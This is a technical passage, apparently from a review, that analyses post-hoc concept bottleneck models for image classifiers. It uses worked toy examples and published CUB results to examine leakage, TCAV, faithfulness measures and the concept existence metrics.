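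A case with $m = 2$ shows this in numbers. Let a network have three channels, the third always equal to the sum of the first two, so that every feature vector has the form $(z_1, z_2, z_1 + z_2)$. Draw two directions without looking at any picture, say (1, −2, 1) and (−1, 0, 2), and name them "red crown" and "white throat". The scores are

$$c_1 = z_1 - 2z_2 + (z_1 + z_2) = 2z_1 - z_2,$$
$$c_2 = -z_1 + 2(z_1 + z_2) = z_1 + 2z_2.$$

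Solving these two equations gives

$$z_1 = \frac{2c_1 + c_2}{5}, \qquad z_2 = \frac{-c_1 + 2c_2}{5}.$$

Suppose the original network scores species A with the weights (1, 2, 1). The class score is $z_1 + 2z_2 + (z_1 + z_2) = 2z_1 + 3z_2$, which becomes $0.2c_1 + 1.6c_2$ after substituting the solutions. For an image with $z = (1, 1)$, the original score is 5. The concept scores are 1 and 3, and 0.2 × 1 + 1.6 × 3 is also 5.

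The resulting explanation would give white throat as the main reason, contributing 4.8, and red crown as a minor one, contributing 0.2. Swapping the names would not change any prediction.

We could not recover the original score from the first direction alone, because the images $z = (1, 1)$ and $z = (2, 3)$ both have $c_1 = 1$ but their original scores are 5 and 13.

The derivation rests on three assumptions:

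- The features lie exactly in an $m$-dimensional subspace.
- The original network's last step is linear, apart from the function that turns class scores into probabilities.
- The directions are random and number at least $m$. If the model also passes each concept score through a further function, that function must be reversible.

The second assumption describes the usual position of a post-hoc CBM, just before the last layer. The first is an idealisation, because real features at best lie close to such a subspace. If two random directions are nearly parallel within that subspace, the recovery also needs very large weights. These magnify any deviation from the subspace, and the penalty discourages them. The derivation therefore shows that a suitable classifier exists, but not that training will find it. The experiment gives some evidence that training can, because its accuracy came from trained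 classifiers.

### Curved feature spaces

Features may instead lie on a curved surface, or manifold, which can have fewer dimensions than the space around it, just as a rolled-up sheet of paper is still two-dimensional. The Johnson-Lindenstrauss lemma covers part of this case. In its original form, it applies to any finite set of points. A random projection to a moderate number of dimensions, suitably rescaled, preserves all the distances between the points up to a small relative error $\varepsilon$, with high probability. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, two points 10 units apart end up between 9 and 11 units apart.

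Schmalwasser and colleagues apply a version by Baraniuk and Wakin that covers every point on a smooth manifold, including the features of images that nobody has taken yet. The number of random directions it requires is of the order

$$K = O\left(\frac{m\,\log\!\left(dVR\,\tau^{-1}\varepsilon^{-1}\right)\log\!\left(p^{-1}\right)}{\varepsilon^2}\right).$$

Here $m$ is the manifold's own dimension, $V$ its volume, $p$ the probability of failure, and $R$ a measure of how regularly points can cover the manifold. The quantity $1/\tau$ bounds the manifold's curvature, so a more sharply curved manifold needs more directions. $K$ grows in proportion to $m$ but only logarithmically with $d$. A network with 2,000 channels may therefore need only a few more random concepts than one with 500, if the features of both vary in the same number of ways.

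*VLG-CBM* (Srivastava, Yan and Weng, 2024) showed earlier that the expected error of random concepts goes to zero as their number approaches $d$. The manifold version suggests that far fewer can be enough, but the $O$ leaves out a constant, so the formula doesn't determine whether 112 random concepts suffice for CUB. Preserving distances also doesn't make the recovery linear. On a curved manifold, the classifier that undoes the projection may need hidden layers, whereas most post-hoc CBMs use a single linear layer.

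### Leakage

Leakage occurs when concept scores carry information about the class beyond what the named concepts mean. Random concepts are an extreme case, but leakage also occurs with concepts that are roughly right.

Suppose two species of black bird have identical concept labels and the test set has equally many photographs of each. A classifier given only the true concept labels could only guess between them, and would be right half the time. If a post-hoc CBM gets 80 per cent right, the extra accuracy must come from other information in the concept scores. One species might typically score 0.9 on "black throat" and the other 0.7. A reader would take both scores to mean that the bird has a black throat, but the classifier can use the difference to tell the species apart.

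Rounding every score to yes or no would remove that difference, but leakage would still be possible. Eight yes-or-no answers have 256 possible combinations, enough to give each of CUB's 200 species its own code, regardless of what the eight answers are called.

Replacing a trained classifier with a fixed rule can show whether the classifier compensates for bad concepts. Schmalwasser and colleagues tested this on Elements, where they knew the correct rule from concepts to classes. With concept vectors fitted to visually unlike images, the trained classifier was 100 per cent accurate and the fixed rule was 21 per cent accurate.

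Good concept vectors don't prevent leakage either. Vectors from the task's own images classified the concepts without error, yet the trained classifier scored 0.56 on a leakage measure by Schoen and colleagues. (The fixed rule scores zero by definition.) With vectors from unlike images, the concept error rose to 0.49 and the leakage score fell to 0.41. Leakage and wrong concepts are therefore separate faults. On a second measure, based on mutual information, however, the model with the bad vectors leaked more, scoring 0.0048 against 0.0040 for the model with the good ones.

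### Limiting the number of concepts

*VLG-CBM* also proposes a remedy, which is to compare models at the same small number of effective concepts. The number of effective concepts (NEC) is the average number of concepts with a non-zero weight for a class:

$$\text{NEC} = \frac{1}{C}\sum_{k=1}^{C} \#\{\,j : \theta_{jk} \neq 0\,\},$$

where $C$ is the number of classes and $\theta_{jk}$ the weight of concept $j$ for class $k$. If every class on CUB uses all 112 concepts, the NEC is 112. One can tighten the penalty on the weights until the NEC is, say, 5, and compare accuracies there. Explanations also become short enough to read in full, so that a user doesn't see five reasons while another hundred add to the score unseen.

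The recovery argument shows why limiting the number of concepts per class should make it harder for random concepts to reproduce the original class scores. How much harder depends on $m$, the number of independent ways the features vary, because the classifier generally needs about $m$ random concepts to reproduce a score exactly. Five random concepts capture on average a fraction $5/m$ of the squared length of the class's weight vector (counting only the part that lies in the subspace). For $m = 100$ that is 5 per cent, although choosing the best five from a long list does somewhat better. For $m = 2$, as in the example above, two random concepts are enough to reproduce the score exactly, so a limit of five has no effect.

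High accuracy at a low NEC shows that the individual scores are informative about the class, but testing whether each score measures the concept it is named after still requires concept labels. For example, a vector labelled "black throat" that responds to redstarts as a whole would be so useful for recognising redstarts that it would do very well under a tight limit on NEC, possibly better than a vector that responded only to throats.

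### Whether the class score responds to a concept

The usual test of whether a network uses a detectable concept is the TCAV score (short for testing with concept activation vectors). Let $h_k(a)$ be the score of class $k$ when a layer's activations are $a$, and let $v$ be the concept vector. The sensitivity of the class score on image $x$ is the rate at which it changes as the activations move along $v$:

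$$S_k(x) = \nabla h_k(a(x)) \cdot v.$$

The TCAV score is the share of the class's images with a positive sensitivity:

$$\text{TCAV}_k = \frac{\#\{x \in X_k : S_k(x) > 0\}}{\#X_k}.$$

If the score for "zebra" rises along the "striped" vector in 90 of 100 zebra photographs, the TCAV score is 0.9.

Random vectors also have TCAV scores, so Kim and colleagues add a significance test. They compute a TCAV score for each of their repeated fits, then use a two-sided t-test to check whether the mean score differs from 0.5, the value expected if the class score is as likely to fall as to rise.

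The two-channel toy network from the first section shows why the repetition matters. It scores species A with the weights (1, 2), so the sensitivity along the red-crown vector (1, −0.5) is 1 − 1 = 0. A slightly different fit might give (1, −0.45), with a sensitivity of 0.1, and another might give (1, −0.55), with a sensitivity of −0.1. The class score is linear in the features, so the sensitivity is the same for every image, and the TCAV score is 1 for the first refit and 0 for the second. Someone who fitted the vector only once could report that red crown always counts towards species A, or that it never does.

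When 11 of 20 fits have a score of 1, the mean is 0.55 and the t-statistic is about 0.4, far below the 2.1 needed for significance at the 5 per cent level. When 18 of the 20 have a score of 1, the mean is 0.9 and the t-statistic is about 5.8.

Even a significant TCAV score has limits. It counts only the signs of the sensitivities, so a concept that slightly raises every image's class score gets the same TCAV score as one that dominates the decision. As Aysel and colleagues point out, it describes a whole class and can't explain the prediction for a single image. It also tests the concept vector without checking whether the vector matches the concept it is named after, which matters when vectors are as entangled as those for "red" and "triangle" on Elements.

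### Which classifier a post-hoc CBM explains

TCAV examines the original network, but a post-hoc CBM's weights belong to a new final classifier, so they don't show which concepts the original network uses.

The post-hoc CBM and the original network can differ a lot in their answers. In Aysel and colleagues' reproduction on CUB, the post-hoc CBM classified 59.1 per cent of the test photographs correctly, while the network without a bottleneck classified 75.4 per cent correctly. The original network was therefore right and the post-hoc CBM wrong on at least 16.3 per cent of the photographs, which is more than 900. For those photographs, the post-hoc CBM's explanation is for a different answer from the one the network gave.

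Yuksekgonul and colleagues' post-hoc CBM was about as accurate as the reproduction, but they reported only 61.2 per cent accuracy for the underlying network. The bottleneck therefore reduced accuracy by 2.4 points in their results and by 16.3 in the reproduction, although Aysel and colleagues say they used the same network. Whether the bottleneck reduces accuracy only slightly on CUB depends heavily on which baseline is right.

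Class accuracy also varied with how Aysel and colleagues fitted the concept vectors. With 50 positive and 50 negative images per concept, it ranged from 25.3 to 34.1 per cent, depending on how strictly the support vector machine had to fit its examples. With 100 of each, it ranged from 41.5 to 59.1 per cent. They used the most accurate setting for their other experiments, so they chose the concept vectors by a measure that random vectors can also do well on.

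Even if a post-hoc CBM matched the original network exactly, its weights could be misleading. In the two-channel toy network, the concept vectors are (1, −0.5) for red crown and (−1, 0.2) for white throat. They aren't parallel, so a weighted sum of them can reproduce the original weights (1, 2) exactly, with weights of about −7.33 for red crown and −8.33 for white throat. For the photograph with the feature vector (1, 1), the concept scores are 0.5 and −0.8, so the contributions are about −3.67 and 6.67, which add up to the original class score of 3.

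According to this explanation, red crown counts heavily against species A. Yet moving the features along the red-crown vector doesn't change the class score, because the two concept vectors overlap. A step along the red-crown vector raises the red-crown score by 1.25 and lowers the white-throat score by 1.1. With these weights, the first change alters the class score by −9.17 and the second by +9.17, so they cancel. The first section's post-hoc CBM used the weights 2 and −1 and gave red crown as the leading reason in favour of A. So the same concept, with the same vector and photograph, can count for the species, against it or not at all, depending on the classifier and on whether one reads the explanation or moves the features.

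### Hybrids that bypass the concepts

In the hybrid post-hoc CBM, a term called the residual bypasses the concepts, and the class score becomes

$$s_k(x) = \sum_j \theta_{jk}\,u_j(x) + b_k + r_k \cdot f(x).$$

The vector $r_k$ has one weight per channel, so a suitable $r_k$ can turn this sum into the original network's class score whatever the concepts are. In the toy example, the concept weights 2 and −1 are equivalent to the channel weights (3, −1.2). Adding a residual of (−2, 3.2) restores the original channel weights (1, 2).

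For an image with the feature vector (0, 2), the concepts contribute −2.4 to the score for species A and the residual contributes 6.4, for a total of 4. The hybrid outputs A even though every concept in its explanation lowers A's score.

Midavaine and colleagues tested both versions on sound recordings, using AudioCLIP, a relative of CLIP that also handles audio. On UrbanSound8K, a set of city noises, the original model was 61.3 per cent accurate. With concept vectors from the text encoder, the post-hoc CBM reached 55.8 per cent and its hybrid 60.3 per cent. With concept vectors fitted to examples, they reached 41.1 and 46.2 per cent. On ESC-50, a set of environmental sounds, the original model was 67.0 per cent accurate. The post-hoc CBM and its hybrid both reached only 28.0 per cent with the text encoder's vectors, and 40.0 and 41.0 per cent with fitted vectors.

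Midavaine and colleagues take the audio results as support for the claim that post-hoc CBMs preserve performance. The UrbanSound8K figures for the text encoder's vectors fit that claim, but the ESC-50 figures don't. The plain model's accuracy is what matters for judging the concepts, since they can't be credited with what the residual adds. It would be just as useful to know how much the residual contributes to each prediction, because a hybrid can rely on its concepts for one photograph and override them for the next.

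### Comparing an explanation with the network's output

If an explanation is meant to describe the original network, one can try to compute the network's output from the explanation and measure the error. Kumar and Ahuja proposed such a measure, called Surrogate Faithfulness (SURF), in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* (2026). They study unsupervised methods, which extract directions from a network's features without being given concept names. They distinguish these methods from concept bottleneck models because those models replace the network they explain.

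A surrogate is a function that turns an explanation back into class scores. Kumar and Ahuja argue that it should be as simple as possible, since it stands for the reasoning that a reader has to do. If the surrogate needs a neural network of its own, the explanation has only moved the difficulty elsewhere. Theirs multiplies each concept score by the concept's stated importance for a class and adds up the products. They then compare all the class scores with the network's, and also all the class probabilities:

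$$\text{error} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_i |p_i - \hat p_i|,$$

averaged over the images, where $p_i$ is the network's probability for class $i$ and $\hat p_i$ the surrogate's. The error is 0 for identical probabilities and 1 for probabilities with no overlap. If the network gives three classes 0.9, 0.1 and 0 and the surrogate gives them 0.4, 0.35 and 0.25, both favour the first class, but the error is 0.5.

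Kumar and Ahuja tested the measure on explanations whose quality they already knew. For a ResNet-50 that sorts photographs into the object categories of the Caltech-101 dataset, they used the last layer's weights as a perfect explanation, which had a probability error of 0. Randomising the importances raised the error to 0.862, and randomising the concept vectors as well raised it to 0.883.

When only the importances were randomised, the surrogate still picked the network's top class for 97.5 per cent of the images. Top-class agreement therefore hardly changes when the importances are wrong, even though they are a large part of an explanation's content. Two older measures did worse. One ignores importances, so the explanation with random importances got a perfect score. The other trains a small neural network as its surrogate, and in one version its top-class agreement was 9.0 per cent for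 the perfect explanation and 97.6 per cent for the fully random one.

Seven existing methods, each allowed five concepts per class, were then used to explain the same ResNet-50. A sparse autoencoder had the lowest probability error, 0.195. A method called ICE matched the network's top class for 98.9 per cent of the images, but its probability error was 0.628. On a second task, predicting attributes of faces, only three of the six methods that could run did clearly better than chance. On a third, estimating age, the sparse autoencoder was off by 3.67 years on average and the one other usable method by 32.6. Adding concepts didn't reliably help and made some methods worse. Kumar and Ahuja suggest this is partly because most of the methods find each class's concepts using only that class's images, so the concepts describe images of other classes badly.

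SURF covers only a network's last layer, and Kumar and Ahuja say it should be used with a separate test of whether people can interpret the concepts. The three-channel example shows why that second test is necessary. With the weights 0.2 and 1.6, its random directions reproduce the class score exactly, so they would pass a comparison of outputs whatever they were named.

In *ConSim*, Poché, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) measured the usefulness of explanations for text classifiers more directly, by giving the explanations to a language model and having it predict the classifier's answers on new texts. Concepts from singular value decomposition, a standard way of finding the main directions in data, scored higher on several existing metrics than concepts from non-negative matrix factorisation, which represents data as a sum of parts with nothing subtracted. However, the language model predicted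 the classifier's answers better with the concepts from non-negative matrix factorisation.

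## Whether the concepts named in an explanation are in the image

A classifier can reproduce a network's scores exactly with concepts whose names mean nothing, so the names need a separate test. The most direct test is to check whether the photograph shows the named concept. For example, if an explanation gives "white throat" as a reason, one can check whether CUB's annotators recorded a white throat on that bird.

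Aysel and colleagues turned this check into two measures: the concept existence metric, which applies to the explanation of a single photograph, and the concept global importance metric, which compares a whole model's weights and scores for every species with the labels. *xAI-CV* (2025), a survey of explanation methods in computer vision, lists both among the metrics for concept bottleneck models.

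### The concept existence metric

Take a photograph $i$ that the model assigns to class $k$. Rank all the concepts by their contribution $\theta_{jk}\hat u_{ij}$ (weight times score). Let $q_{i1}$ be the concept in first place, $q_{i2}$ the one in second place, and so on, and let $\Lambda_i$ be the set of concepts present in the image. The metric is

$$\rho_l = \frac{1}{l}\sum_{s=1}^{l} \mathbf{1}\left[\,q_{is} \in \Lambda_i\,\right],$$

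where the bracket counts 1 if the concept is in the set and 0 if it isn't. This is the share of the top $l$ concepts that are present, and one then averages it over the test images.

For the American redstart, the five largest contributions came from white throat, white back, plain head, black throat and mainly white plumage. Only the plain head and the black throat are right. The metric is therefore 0 for the top concept, 1/3 for the top three and 2/5 for the top five.

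The redstart is one of six randomly selected test photographs that Aysel and colleagues print with their explanations. The explanations for four of the others also have two correct concepts out of five. The explanation for the sixth, a brown pelican, has none. It lists a perching-like shape, a yellow nape, a multicoloured back, mainly yellow plumage and a bill shorter than the head, although the pelican's bill is much longer than its head.

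The paper ranks concepts by the "magnitude" of their contributions, which could mean their absolute value. If it does, the list can include concepts that count against the predicted species, and a reader couldn't tell them from those that count for it.

### Results on CUB

The model is the reproduced post-hoc CBM, built on a ResNet-18 and CUB's 112 concepts. Aysel and colleagues ranked the concepts by contribution, by weight alone and by score alone. The figures are the percentages of top-ranked concepts that were present in the image.

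| Concepts ranked by | All test images, top 1 | Top 3 | Top 5 | Correctly classified, top 1 | Top 3 | Top 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 39.2 | 37.9 | 37.1 | 48.5 | 46.8 | 44.8 |
| Score | 84.3 | 80.1 | 77.2 | 85.4 | 82.1 | 80.7 |
| Contribution | 49.3 | 44.3 | 41.2 | 55.4 | 49.1 | 45.8 |

The concept with the largest contribution was absent from about half the photographs, and from 45 per cent of those the model classified correctly. Ranking concepts by score gives much better figures, but Aysel and colleagues base their argument on contributions because a concept with a high score and a weight near zero has almost no effect on the prediction.

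The paper doesn't report figures for the misclassified photographs, but one can work them out from the model's accuracy of 59.1 per cent. In those photographs, the top concept was present about 40 per cent of the time when concepts were ranked by contribution, 26 per cent by weight and 83 per cent by score. Ranking by weight does worst because the weights belong to the wrong species. Naming an absent concept isn't necessarily a fault in the explanation. If a model mistakes a redstart for a species with a white throat because it scored "white throat" too high, a truthful explanation has to name the white throat. The correctly classified photographs are therefore the fairer test.

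If each photograph counts as an independent case, the sampling error is about 1.3 percentage points either way for the 49.3 per cent and 1.7 for the 55.4 per cent. But photographs of one species aren't independent. When the ranking uses weights alone, every photograph that the model assigns to a species gets the same list. If the labels are class-level too, the 48.5 per cent is based on at most 200 yes-or-no outcomes, one per species, and the error is 7 points or more.

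### Baselines

Aysel and colleagues compare their figures with the ideal of 100 per cent and give no chance level, but other published figures allow an estimate of it.

If the 112 concept names were shuffled among the 112 vectors, the metric, averaged over all shuffles, would equal the share of the concepts present in an average image. No source gives this share directly, but several figures narrow it down. A figure from Koh and colleagues suggests that one label in ten is "present", which would be 11 concepts per image. But that figure is an average of each concept's ratio of present to absent labels, and averaging ratios understates the share. For example, two concepts with ratios of 1:1 and 1:17 average 1:9, or one label in ten, although 28 per cent of their labels are "present". The F1 score they measured for linear probes implies a share of at least 16 per cent, or 18 concepts, if it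 pools all the labels.

The share of concepts that can be true of one bird also has a rough ceiling of 25 per cent. The 112 concepts still include answers to all 28 of the annotators' questions, so with one answer per question at most 28 concepts could be true, though an annotator who gives two colours for a wing would exceed this. A concept named at random would therefore be right roughly one time in five. The top contribution is right 49.3 per cent of the time, two to three times as often.

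A harder baseline to beat is naming the most common concept every time. *DiConStruct* (2024), which explains classifiers through causal graphs of concepts, reports that black eyes are true of 83.75 per cent of the CUB images, a bill shorter than the head of 56.11 per cent and a perching-like shape of 48.68 per cent. Answering "black eyes" for every photograph would therefore score about 84 per cent, about the same as the ranking by score (84.3) and far better than the ranking by contribution.

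So the most impressive result is not by itself evidence that the model recognises anything in the picture. The longer lists are more informative. Always naming the three most common concepts would give 62.8 per cent, against 80.1 per cent for the three with the highest scores. With five concepts, the fixed list could reach at most 57.2 per cent, against 77.2 per cent. The bird therefore has the high-scoring concepts more often than always naming the most common ones would explain.

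The ranking by contribution falls below the fixed lists, but that comparison is unfair to it. "Black eyes" is nearly always true and nearly useless as a reason, because most species have them. A good reason separates one species from others, so it tends to be a rarer attribute, and naming rarer attributes correctly is harder. One can allow for this by subtracting from each result the share $p_j$ of all images in which the named concept $j$ is present:

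$$\text{lift}_l = \frac{1}{l}\sum_{s=1}^{l}\left(\mathbf{1}\left[\,q_{is}\in\Lambda_i\,\right] - p_{q_{is}}\right).$$

Naming the same list of concepts for every image then scores zero on average. Naming black eyes on a black-eyed bird scores 0.16, whereas correctly naming an attribute that 5 per cent of birds have scores 0.95. Computing the lift for the post-hoc CBM would require knowing how often it named each concept, and the published averages don't include this.

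### Absence as evidence

The metric counts every absent concept as a failure, but the absence of an attribute can be a good reason. A birdwatcher who rules out a white-throated species because the bird's throat is black has used the concept "white throat" correctly. This objection is not in the paper, but it follows from the formula.

The toy network gives a score of 0.5 for red crown and −0.8 for white throat. Let the weights for species A be 2 and −2, and suppose that the bird has a red crown and no white throat. The contributions are

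- red crown: 2 × 0.5 = 1.0
- white throat: (−2) × (−0.8) = 1.6

The score is high for the concept the bird has and low for the one it lacks, and both weights suit a red-crowned species without a white throat. But white throat, which the bird lacks, contributes more, so the existence metric for the top concept is 0 even though the scores and weights are correct.

The effect on an average can be large. Suppose that half of a model's leading reasons are attributes it predicts are present, half are attributes it predicts are absent, and 90 per cent of the predictions in each half are correct. The metric would be 0.5 × 90 + 0.5 × 10 = 50 per cent. Models that make few mistakes about the bird and models that make many can therefore both get the same result as the post-hoc CBM.

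Some of the printed explanations seem to name a concept because it is absent from the image. "Black breast" is the second reason given for an ivory gull, which is white all over, and "white belly" is the first for a bronzed cowbird, which is dark. Checking for a bill shorter than the head makes sense before answering "brown pelican", because many birds in CUB have such a bill and its absence rules them out. "Mainly yellow" is harder to defend on the same photograph, since few birds are mainly yellow and its absence rules out little. The signs of the weights and scores would show whether absence counted as evidence in these cases, but the paper prints only the concept names.

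With the signs, one could measure whether the model is right about each concept it relies on, present or absent. Let $\tilde u_{ij}$ be the concept score measured from the boundary of the concept's own linear classifier, so that a positive value means "present". The share of correct verdicts among the top $l$ concepts is

$$\frac{1}{l}\sum_{s=1}^{l}\mathbf{1}\left[\,\tilde u_{i q_{is}} > 0 \ \text{ exactly when }\ q_{is}\in\Lambda_i\,\right].$$

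If both boundaries in the toy example are at zero, this gives 1 instead of 0 for the top concept. But it brings back the base-rate problem, because "absent" is the right answer for most concepts on most birds. The results would have to be reported separately for concepts the model treats as present and those it treats as absent.

*How Finely Can Vision-Language Models See Biology?* (2026) avoids the same problem by using multiple-choice questions, each about one property of one part and with exactly one correct option. Always answering "no" does well on CUB's 312 attributes, so the test doesn't use yes/no questions. For a post-hoc CBM, one could similarly check whether the right throat colour scores highest among the five throat colours in the list. The scores would first need a common scale, because a longer concept vector gives larger scores.

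### Comparing the model with each species

The concept global importance metric drops the individual photograph. Let $V_{jk}$ be the label of concept $j$ for species $k$, a number between 0 and 1, and let $\bar U_{jk}$ be the average score of concept $j$ over the test photographs that the model correctly assigned to species $k$. For each concept there is a row of 200 labels, a row of 200 weights and a row of 200 average scores. The metric has three forms, all of them cosine similarities with the row of labels:

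$$\rho_j^{(1)} = \cos(\theta_{j\cdot},\, V_{j\cdot}), \qquad \rho_j^{(2)} = \cos(\bar U_{j\cdot},\, V_{j\cdot}), \qquad \rho_j^{(3)} = \cos(\theta_{j\cdot} \odot \bar U_{j\cdot},\, V_{j\cdot}).$$

The first uses the weights, the second uses the average scores, and the third uses their products, where $\odot$ means entry-by-entry multiplication. Taking the columns instead of the rows gives a value for each species across the 112 concepts.

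Aysel and colleagues expected a meaningful model to have values close to 1, but the values they found varied widely, and many were low or negative. Black eye colour had the lowest value of any concept by weights, −0.63, and the highest by average scores, 0.82. By products it had −0.33. Buff bill colour was positive by weights, at 0.52, and negative by average scores, at −0.43. Among the species, the values by weights were −0.02 for the spotted catbird and 0.05 for the pelagic cormorant, which Aysel and colleagues interpreted as no similarity to the labels. Most other species, including the American redstart at 0.28, were between 0.1 and 0.5.

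An ideal of 1 is too strict, though, for the same reason as before. Consider a classifier that gives a species a weight of +1 for every concept it has and −1 for every concept it lacks. If the species has $n$ of the 112 concepts, the cosine with its labels is

$$\frac{n}{\sqrt{112}\,\sqrt{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{n}{112}}.$$

With 18 to 28 concepts, that is only 0.40 to 0.50, even though every weight has the right sign. A classifier could reach 1 only by giving a weight of exactly zero to every concept the species lacks. The Pacific loon's 0.48, at the top of the range for species, is therefore about the best this classifier could do, and the redstart's 0.28 is mediocre but not close to meaningless.

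The product-based form has the same weakness. If a concept's scores and weights are both +1 for the species that have it and −1 for the rest, all the products are +1. When one species in ten has the concept, the cosine between these products and the labels is only √0.1, or 0.32, even though the model detects the concept perfectly and uses it correctly.

### Constants that change the metrics but not the predictions

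The class scores $s_k$ become probabilities through the softmax function:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{s_k}}{\sum_m e^{s_m}}.$$

Adding the same number $a$ to concept $j$'s weight for every species changes every class score by $a\hat u_{ij}$. This multiplies the numerator and denominator of each class probability by the same factor, so the probabilities stay the same and both sets of weights define the same classifier.

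Two sets of weights that give the same predictions can still have very different values on the global metric. Suppose three species have the labels (1, 1, 0) for a concept, and the concept's weights for them are (1, −1, 0). The cosine is 0, which means no similarity. Adding 2 to each weight gives (3, 1, 2) and leaves the predictions unchanged, but the cosine rises to 4 / (√2 × √14), or 0.76, which indicates strong similarity. A penalty on the size of the weights would favour one added constant over the others, but not because it matches the labels better.

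The result for black eyes depends on such a constant. Black eyes are present in 83.75 per cent of the images, and a species lacks the class-level label only if at most half of its photographs show them. If every species has roughly the same number of photographs, at most about 32.5 per cent of the species can lack the label. When at least 67.5 per cent of the species have a label, the cosine between the labels and weights that average zero over the species can't be below −√0.325, or −0.57. The reported cosine is −0.63, so the weights for black eyes must be negative on average. That average doesn't affect the predictions, because it changes every species' score by the same amount.

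The 0.82 for the average scores, the best value among the 112 concepts, is no more informative, because a score that does not depend on the bird at all could reach it. If every species had the same positive score for black eyes, the cosine with the labels would be at least √0.675, or about 0.82. A concept can also get a negative value even though its scores separate the species perfectly. With labels (1, 1, 0) and average scores (−0.1, −0.1, −1), the two species that have the concept score higher than the third, yet the cosine is −0.14.

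These constants don't affect the Pearson correlation, which subtracts each row's average before computing the cosine. For the weights (1, −1, 0) and (3, 1, 2) it gives the same answer, zero. With the three negative scores it gives 1.

Adding the same constant to a concept's weight for every class can also change the existence metric. In the toy example, let species B have a weight of −1 for red crown and 0 for white throat. Species A's score is 2.6 and species B's is −0.5, a lead of 3.1. Adding 2 to both white-throat weights changes the scores to 1.0 and −2.1, and the lead is still 3.1. But white throat now contributes nothing to A's score and lowers B's instead. Red crown becomes the largest contributor to A's score, and the existence metric rises from 0 to 1.

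A second kind of constant arises because the concept scores leave out the offsets of the concepts' linear classifiers. Suppose that the boundaries in the toy example are at −0.5 for red crown and −0.6 for white throat. Measured from these boundaries, the scores are 1.0 and −0.2. With the weights 2 and −2, the contributions become 2.0 and 0.4, so red crown contributes much more. Adding a constant of 0.2 to A's score restores the total of 2.6, and similar adjustments for the other species keep all predictions the same.

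The final classifier in Aysel and colleagues' model has a constant of this kind, which the contributions don't include. The constant can't change the order of the concepts within a class, but it can make up part of the score that a list of concepts appears to explain. Its size depends on where the zero point of the concept scores is set.

An explanation that compares two species avoids both problems. To say why the model chose A over B, one can rank the concepts by

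$$(\theta_{jA} - \theta_{jB})(\hat u_{ij} - t_j),$$

where $t_j$ is the boundary of concept $j$. A constant added to the weights cancels in the first bracket, and a shift of the scores cancels in the second. In the toy example this gives 3 × 1.0 = 3.0 for red crown and (−2) × (−0.2) = 0.4 for white throat, under either version of the weights.

### What counts as present

The existence metric also depends on whether the labels describe individual images or whole classes. Aysel and colleagues write that the metric needs per-image annotations, but the usual 112-concept version of CUB has class-level labels, and the paper isn't explicit about which kind they used to decide whether a concept was present. With class-level labels, a model could score 100 per cent on every photograph it classified correctly by identifying the species and outputting that species' attributes, even if it hadn't detected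 attributes such as throat colour in the photograph.

Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, compared the two kinds of label and found that they agree on only about 82 per cent of image-concept pairs. Keeping only the labels the annotators were most certain of discards nearly half of the pairs but raises agreement only to about 84 per cent, so doubtful labels aren't the main cause of the disagreement. The causes include hidden parts, differences within a species and annotators' mistakes. For example, one annotator marked features of the body and tail in a photograph that shows only the head.

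In 64 to 65 per cent of the disagreements, the annotator saw a concept that the class-level label marks as absent. An explanation could therefore name something plainly in the picture and still be marked wrong. Per-image labels would not necessarily improve the result, because there are far more absent labels than present ones and each is less likely to be wrong. If 16 to 25 per cent of the class-level labels are "present", then about 14 to 15 per cent of the absent labels conflict with the annotator's judgement, compared with 26 to 40 per cent of the present ones. Assuming that the 49.3 per cent is based on class-level labels, and that the labels for top-ranked concepts are as unreliable as the rest, per-image labels would lower it to between 37 and 45 per cent.

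In the same audit, Saralajew and colleagues trained classifiers on the per-image concept labels alone, without photographs, and the best identified the species 37.5 per cent of the time. The post-hoc CBM reached 59.1 per cent using scores for the same 112 concepts. They treat 37 per cent as a reference point, not a limit, because the labels are noisy and a photograph shows gradations that a yes-or-no label can't record. Still, the gap suggests leakage, and a list of attributes could not explain the accuracy that comes from leakage even if every name on it were correct.

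### Which conclusions survive

The clearest result, which does not depend on any of the disputed assumptions, is that someone who reads the post-hoc CBM's top-ranked names as a description of the bird will often be misled. According to the labels, the first name is wrong for about half of all photographs and for 45 per cent of the correctly classified ones. In many of these cases the model may have used the concept's absence as evidence, but a user who sees "white throat" without a plus or minus sign cannot tell that it means "no white throat". Equivalent weights might produce a better list or a worse one. At the least, an explanation should state for each concept whether the model treated it as present and which alternative species it counted against.

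The existence metric doesn't support the stronger reading that the network fails to recognise the concepts. The top three and top five concepts by score are present much more often than the most common concepts would be, so the vectors carry some information about what the birds look like. Class-level labels can't show how much of that information comes from the attributes and how much from recognising the species. The low and negative values of the global metric are even weaker evidence that the network fails to recognise the concepts, at least until someone recomputes them as correlations, and the −0.63 for black eyes isn't evidence that the model has the concept reversed.

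Aysel and colleagues describe the metrics as sanity checks on whether a model identifies its concepts correctly, not as measures of how useful an explanation is. Few datasets have the necessary labels, although the existence metric needs them only for the few top-ranked concepts in each test image, and they warn that researchers may tune their models to the one dataset everybody uses. They also expect that an ordinary concept bottleneck model trained on per-image labels would do better, but it would require the annotation that post-hoc models are meant to avoid. They recommend also examining individual concepts and images, because a couple of averages hide most of the detail.

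## What happens when concepts are learned from other images or machine-made labels

To build a post-hoc CBM without labelling the training images by hand, an analyst can either fit the concept vectors to a separate set of images that someone has already labelled or have another model label the training images. Neither method learns the vectors from correct labels on the images they are supposed to explain. Schmalwasser and colleagues worked out when this causes problems and how to measure them.

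### Borrowed images and surrogate labels

Borrowed images usually come from the Broden dataset, and many of its pictures show rooms and streets. A "beak" vector fitted to Broden's photographs then has to work on bird portraits.

Labels made by another model are called surrogate labels. In *Label-free Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023), Oikarinen, Das and colleagues take them from CLIP. CLIP's image encoder turns the photograph $x$ into a vector $e_V(x)$, its text encoder turns the concept name $t_k$ into a vector $e_T(t_k)$, and the label is their similarity:

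$$\tilde c_k(x) = \cos\big(e_V(x),\, e_T(t_k)\big).$$

A new linear layer on the frozen network then learns to reproduce these numbers. One variant of the similarity measure standardises the entries and cubes them before taking the cosine. An entry four times as large as another then counts 64 times as much, so weak matches have little effect.

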